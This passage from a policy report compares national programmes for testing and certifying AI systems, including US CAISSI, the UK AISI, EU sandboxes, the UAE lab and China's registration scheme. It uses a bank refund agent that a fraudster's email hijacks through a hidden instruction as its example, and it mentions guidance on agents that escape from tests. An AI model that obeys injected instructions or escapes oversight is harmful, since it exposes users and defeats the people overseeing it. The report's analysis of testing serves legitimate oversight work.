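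Insurers currently have little claims data for AI agents, and past claims may be a poor guide when attacks change quickly. Unlike losses from car accidents, losses may also come all at once, because a fraudster who finds an email that works on one agent can send it to every bank that uses the same model. AIUC warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". An insurer that gave discounts for a single certificate could find that all its certified customers had the same weakness.

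## What have governments built so far?

Unlike a private certifier, a government could certify the bank's refund agent without having to win the bank's business. Few governments do this. Of the programmes described here, only the United Arab Emirates' awards a national mark to AI agents that pass a security test, and its announcement gave no pass criteria. The United States and the United Kingdom have long experience of testing advanced models, but neither issues certificates, and both focus largely on how a model could be misused. The EU has stronger legal powers than either, but its test facilities mainly help companies develop products.

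### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers.

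The U.S. AI Safety Institute was too small to employ its own specialists in nuclear weapons, viruses and military equipment, so it drew on those at other agencies. In November 2024 it formed a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included the Defense Department, the NSA, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests and carry out red teaming together. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

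Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. That is about two a month since August 2024. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings.

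NIST does not say how many of the 40 evaluations measured resistance to attack. Some of CAISI's work clearly did, including its hijacking tests and its combined attack on ChatGPT Agent. But NIST describes the agreements mainly as a way to understand what models can do and what that means for national security.

The centre, which became CAISSI later in 2026, has no power to act on what it finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither the developers nor the rest of the federal government has a legal duty to listen to it.

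### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

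Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. This first, limited release may come well before the public gets the model. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

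Two other parts of the order could help the bank secure its servers. CISA is supposed to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury is to run a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Neither measure would test whether the bank's refund agent follows instructions in a fraudster's email.

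The order brought no new money. The Congressional Research Service also warns that important developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short. Collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create a new target for spies.

The White House said in early August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The tests are meant to gauge a model's offensive capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Semafor's *View* reports that officials had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Politico's sources said it would cover only the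 most advanced American models. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

So the framework existed by December 2026, but outsiders could not tell how well it worked, or how many models had been through it.

Events that summer also raised doubts about how voluntary the arrangement was. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models under an export control order, followed by two weeks in which OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 only to about 100 selected organisations. The government published no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy, a policy consultant, suspects that developers complied because resisting would have been worse for them.

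Test results seem to have had little influence on these decisions. According to Transformer, CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and the centre's director was briefed on what the model could do. But the outcome depended mostly on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and officials may have had classified evidence.

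### CAISSI's money, leaders and publications

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer also reports a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the annual total to about $15 million.

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), a news report of 8 November, puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The two ratios are compatible because Transformer counts the loan. The first implies a British budget of about $80 million (eight times $10 million), and the second implies just under $90 million (six times $15 million).

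The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director while leading the office that oversees the centre. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent director.

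In June the administration told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Buyers no longer see its findings on particular models, but it can evidently still publish advice. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing the guidance on agents that escape from tests. The Associated Press's description of the centre as having stopped publishing its research is therefore a little too broad.

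Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a Reuters summary of a similar story in The Information. In that story, a White House official said that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. All these sources are unnamed, but they include people on both sides of the dispute, so control probably shifted to some extent.

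Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, because advisers often need to avoid embarrassing the person they advise to keep their influence.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It replied that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his science and technology council, and would ensure continued American leadership. Michael Kratsios, one of the two White House officials who would oversee the transferred staff, had told Congress in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said it struggled to recruit experts who could earn much more in industry.

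Congress was considering several ways to strengthen the system in late 2026:

- H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would put the centre on a legal footing and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.
- The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.
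- The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say that MONITOR would require approval for every release of an advanced model, which they regard as close to the administration's existing practice.

The White House is relying partly on private auditors. Under the September accord, companies are to hire them by 31 December 2026, and an independent oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). It is unclear how the auditors' work will relate to CAISSI's.

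### Testing for the armed forces

Military buyers face a more dangerous version of the bank's problem. An enemy who finds a way to fool a targeting system has strong reasons to use it and keep it secret.

In 2023 the US National Academies completed a study for the Air Force on how to test systems that contain AI. It found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to do this, and recommended putting one senior official in charge. It also treated deliberate attacks on AI as a risk that testers had to examine separately from ordinary failures.

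DARPA's SABER programme is the closest successor to the agency's GARD research, which produced tools for attacking models in a laboratory. SABER aims to build a military red team that attacks AI in battlefield systems, where an attacker might combine altered objects, radio interference and a conventional computer intrusion.

NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. It also directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing data centres and AI technologies, which could include joint testing. The NSA does its share of this work through its AI Security Center, which The Vanguard USA calls by its newer name, the Super Intelligence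 Security Center.

SABER is research, and the memorandum sets no pass mark. A military programme can still test against what intelligence agencies know about real opponents, which a civilian certifier usually cannot do. The results then stay classified, so a bank learns nothing from them even if its model shares a weakness the tests found.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI is part of the technology ministry, DSIT. Like CAISSI, it has no regulatory powers and depends on developers to provide their models. It has still obtained deep access, including the prototypes and weakened safeguards that OpenAI supplied in 2025, and it publishes some of its findings and test software.

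Transformer considers UK AISI more effective than CAISI. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is only moderate evidence of a difference in skill, because CAISI may have reported findings that the companies could not publish. But it does show that UK AISI finds weaknesses in the most advanced models, which is the purpose of its larger budget.

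UK AISI is also better connected within government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its findings can therefore reach officials who write rules or defend networks, even though it cannot order a developer to do anything.

The British programme is vulnerable because American companies build most of the models it aims to test. The US government could use an export control to cut off British testers, even if the developer was willing to help them. The 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 showed how quickly such a decision can take effect. A written agreement with a developer offers little protection against this, so a national programme that relies on foreign models also needs an understanding with the foreign government.

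The British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with £8.22 million of initial funding. Its partners include GCHQ (the British signals intelligence agency), the defence ministry's research laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. It studies how hostile states and criminals might attack AI systems and how to stop them. This research could give testers better attacks and defences to use, but the laboratory doesn't certify AI systems.

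The Centre for AI Measurement is part of the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards so that a kilogram or a second means the same everywhere. The laboratory could use that experience to organise the regular proficiency tests that AI red teams seem to lack.

### The European Union

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, request access to them, including to their source code, and fine providers that refuse. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has this power. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must also do their own adversarial testing and protect the models adequately against attack.

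This power is meant for checking compliance and investigating serious risks. It does not give the bank a certificate for its agent. The Commission also needs skilled testers to use any access it obtains.

Companies can try out products at the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities. The EU and national governments launched four networks of these facilities in 2023, with a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years. The networks cover agriculture and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities. A company might test a weeding robot on a real farm or a diagnostic program in a hospital. The facilities are operating, but they are mostly designed to show whether a product works in realistic conditions, and none of the four networks covers finance.

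Regulatory sandboxes would suit the bank better, since the authority that supervises the test can also advise on the law. Member states have until August 2027 to set them up. Spain started early with a pilot under a 2023 royal decree, which later admitted 12 high-risk systems. In December 2026, many other member states still had no sandbox in operation.

Under the AI Act, authorities and certifiers must take a sandbox's exit report into account favourably and speed up the formal assessment to a reasonable extent. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith also avoids fines for breaches of the Act during the test, though it remains liable for any harm to others. These benefits reward cooperation with the authority, but the report's value as evidence of security depends on whether anyone attacked the system, which the Act leaves to the plan.

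### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE's National AI Test and Validation Lab comes closest to what the bank is looking for. The country's Cyber Security Council announced it on 4 May 2026 with the American networking company Cisco and the software company Open Innovation AI. *UAE Cyber Security Council, Cisco, Open Innovation AI establish national AI test* (2026), by the state news agency WAM, says the laboratory is already operating and can assess models, agents and applications. The assessments cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks, the integrity of model weights, and an agent's use of tools. Systems that pass receive a national certification mark.

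The announcement reports no results and does not specify how many attacks the laboratory tries, how many may succeed, how long the mark lasts or whether an update cancels it. It says the laboratory will compare systems with ISO/IEC 42001, MITRE ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and OWASP's lists, but none of these sets a limit on successful attacks. The laboratory must have some internal rule for deciding which systems pass. Until it publishes this rule, buyers cannot tell whether the mark means more than a private certificate.

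The laboratory aims to examine tens of thousands of agents a year, and the head of Open Innovation AI thinks the number might reach hundreds of thousands. At that scale, it will have to rely almost entirely on automated attacks, although skilled people have repeatedly outperformed such attacks against language models. Suppose it tests 20,000 agents a year, and each needs the 5,800 trials that the bank needed to limit the risk from a persistent fraudster. At two minutes a trial, the tests would keep about 440 simulated workplaces running day and night, which is possible with enough computers. But if a human expert spent only two days on each agent, the laboratory would need about 180 full-time experts.

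The laboratory does much of its testing with its suppliers' own products. Zawya's *UAE Cyber Security Council, Cisco and Open Innovation AI*, which reproduces the partners' press release, describes the assessments as independent and says the laboratory automates them with Cisco AI Defense and Open Innovation AI's OI AI Security. Cisco also sells AI Defense to companies to protect their own AI applications. If the bank bought it to filter incoming email, the laboratory would be testing a Cisco product with another part of the same product. An attack that Cisco's engineers had not thought of could get past the filter and also be missing from the test.

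The Cyber Security Council, which governs the laboratory, could reduce this problem by adding tools from rival suppliers and hiring people to attack a sample of the certified agents. It could also publish how many systems fail.

### China, Japan, South Korea and India

China has a compulsory scheme with numerical pass marks, though they mostly concern the content of a model's answers. Since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, sets out the tests. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. On a separate set of questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%. A third set contains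 questions the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these, which prevents companies from passing with a model that refuses everything.

Such a test gives fairly consistent results. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 88% would have about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on 1,000 independent questions. A government can therefore set a numerical limit when it defines the task narrowly. But "security" here largely means avoiding forbidden content, including political content, so the refund agent could pass all three parts and still obey an instruction hidden in an email.

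South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, offers a voluntary certificate of AI trustworthiness. The certificate mainly covers how a company develops and manages a system, so it is more like the management certificates offered elsewhere than a red-team test.

Japan AISI has published guides to AI evaluation and red teaming, which companies can use for their own tests. In January 2025, India announced an AI safety institute that works through a network of universities and other partners. Neither effort provides a national certificate for resistance to attack. Singapore has chosen to accredit testing firms instead of certifying AI systems itself.

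### Secret tests and public methods

Governments have good reasons to classify some tests. A benchmark of offensive cyber capability may contain unpatched software flaws or reveal how an intelligence agency breaks into computers. Criminals could use detailed published results to choose a model for each kind of attack. Classification also lets government testers use secret knowledge of real attackers and keeps developers from training on the questions. Semafor's columnist adds that early knowledge of what a model can do is strategically valuable to a government, so it would want to keep that knowledge private anyway.

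The same columnist concedes that nobody would accept secret safety tests for cars or medicines. The Associated Press makes a similar comparison with the US government's crash tests, whose results anyone can look up. Outsiders cannot correct errors in a secret test the way they did in earlier public datasets. Secrecy can also hide political favours. If the government delays one company's model and approves a rival's, nobody outside can check whether the test results justified the difference. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to take the safety of AI on "institutional faith".

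De Mooy proposes a compromise modelled on export controls. For decades, the US government published the thresholds at which encryption or computer hardware needed a licence, such as the length of an encryption key, but kept its assessment methods classified. She wants it to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review of an AI model, the maximum length of the review, the criteria for early access, a way to appeal, and yearly statistics on outcomes.

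The threshold is the hardest of these to copy. Anyone can check the length of an encryption key in advance, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it. A threshold based on computing power, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the earlier federal rule or the 10²⁵ in the EU's, is easier to predict. De Mooy accepts that this is only a rough screen, because better algorithms or further training that uses little computing power can make a model dangerous while it stays below the threshold. Developers could get a provisional answer from the computing threshold and a final one from the classified tests.

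She also wants the developer to be free to release its model if the government does not finish testing in time, as the American AI Security Act would allow. This would stop officials from delaying a company indefinitely without giving a reason. But if the tester is short of staff, the developer could release a dangerous model before testing is finished. A deadline makes sense only if Congress also pays for enough testers.

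The government could publish the rest of De Mooy's list without revealing much that is secret. Knowing how many models it reviewed and delayed in a year would not help anyone attack a computer. If the bank's refund agent depends on a model that the government can switch off for 19 days, the bank needs to know what could trigger a shutdown and how long it might last.

The argument for secrecy is even weaker for tests of how well a system resists attack. Buyers need to see the results, and a laboratory can publish the success rate of hostile emails, the number of attempts and the attackers' skill level without publishing the emails themselves.

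### National programmes compared

| Programme | Legal basis | What testers examine | Access | Budget | What it publishes | Certificate | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISSI | Voluntary agreements | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and some resistance to attack | Five developers, often with weakened safeguards | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with a loan | Guidance, but no new model assessments since June 2026 | No | Operating, without a permanent director |
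| US: framework under Executive Order 14409 | Executive order, voluntary for developers | Offensive cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No new money | Neither the framework nor its metrics | No | Finished in August 2026, with its use undisclosed |
| UK: UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Developers' models, sometimes with weakened safeguards | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Some findings and test software | No | Operating |
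| UK: Laboratory for AI Security Research | Government research programme | Threats to AI and defences against them | Through research partners | £8.22 million at first | Research | No | Research, not a testing service |
| EU: Testing and Experimentation Facilities | EU and national funding | Products in realistic conditions | Companies bring their own products | More than €220 million over five years | Mostly a matter for each facility and customer | No | Operating in four sectors |
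| EU: regulatory sandboxes | AI Act | Whatever the company and authority agree | Voluntary, under supervision | Set by each member state | Exit reports, if both sides agree | No, but the exit report can speed up certification | Due by August 2027, with some pilots |
| UAE: National AI Test and Validation Lab | Governed by the Cyber Security Council | Models, agents and applications, including prompt injection | Organisations submit their systems | Not announced | No pass criteria or results in its announcement | Yes, a national mark | Operating, according to the UAE |
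| China: registration of generative AI | Compulsory for many public services | Mainly forbidden content | Companies test their own services or hire a tester | Companies arrange the tests | Test method, pass marks and lists of registered services | Registration | Operating |
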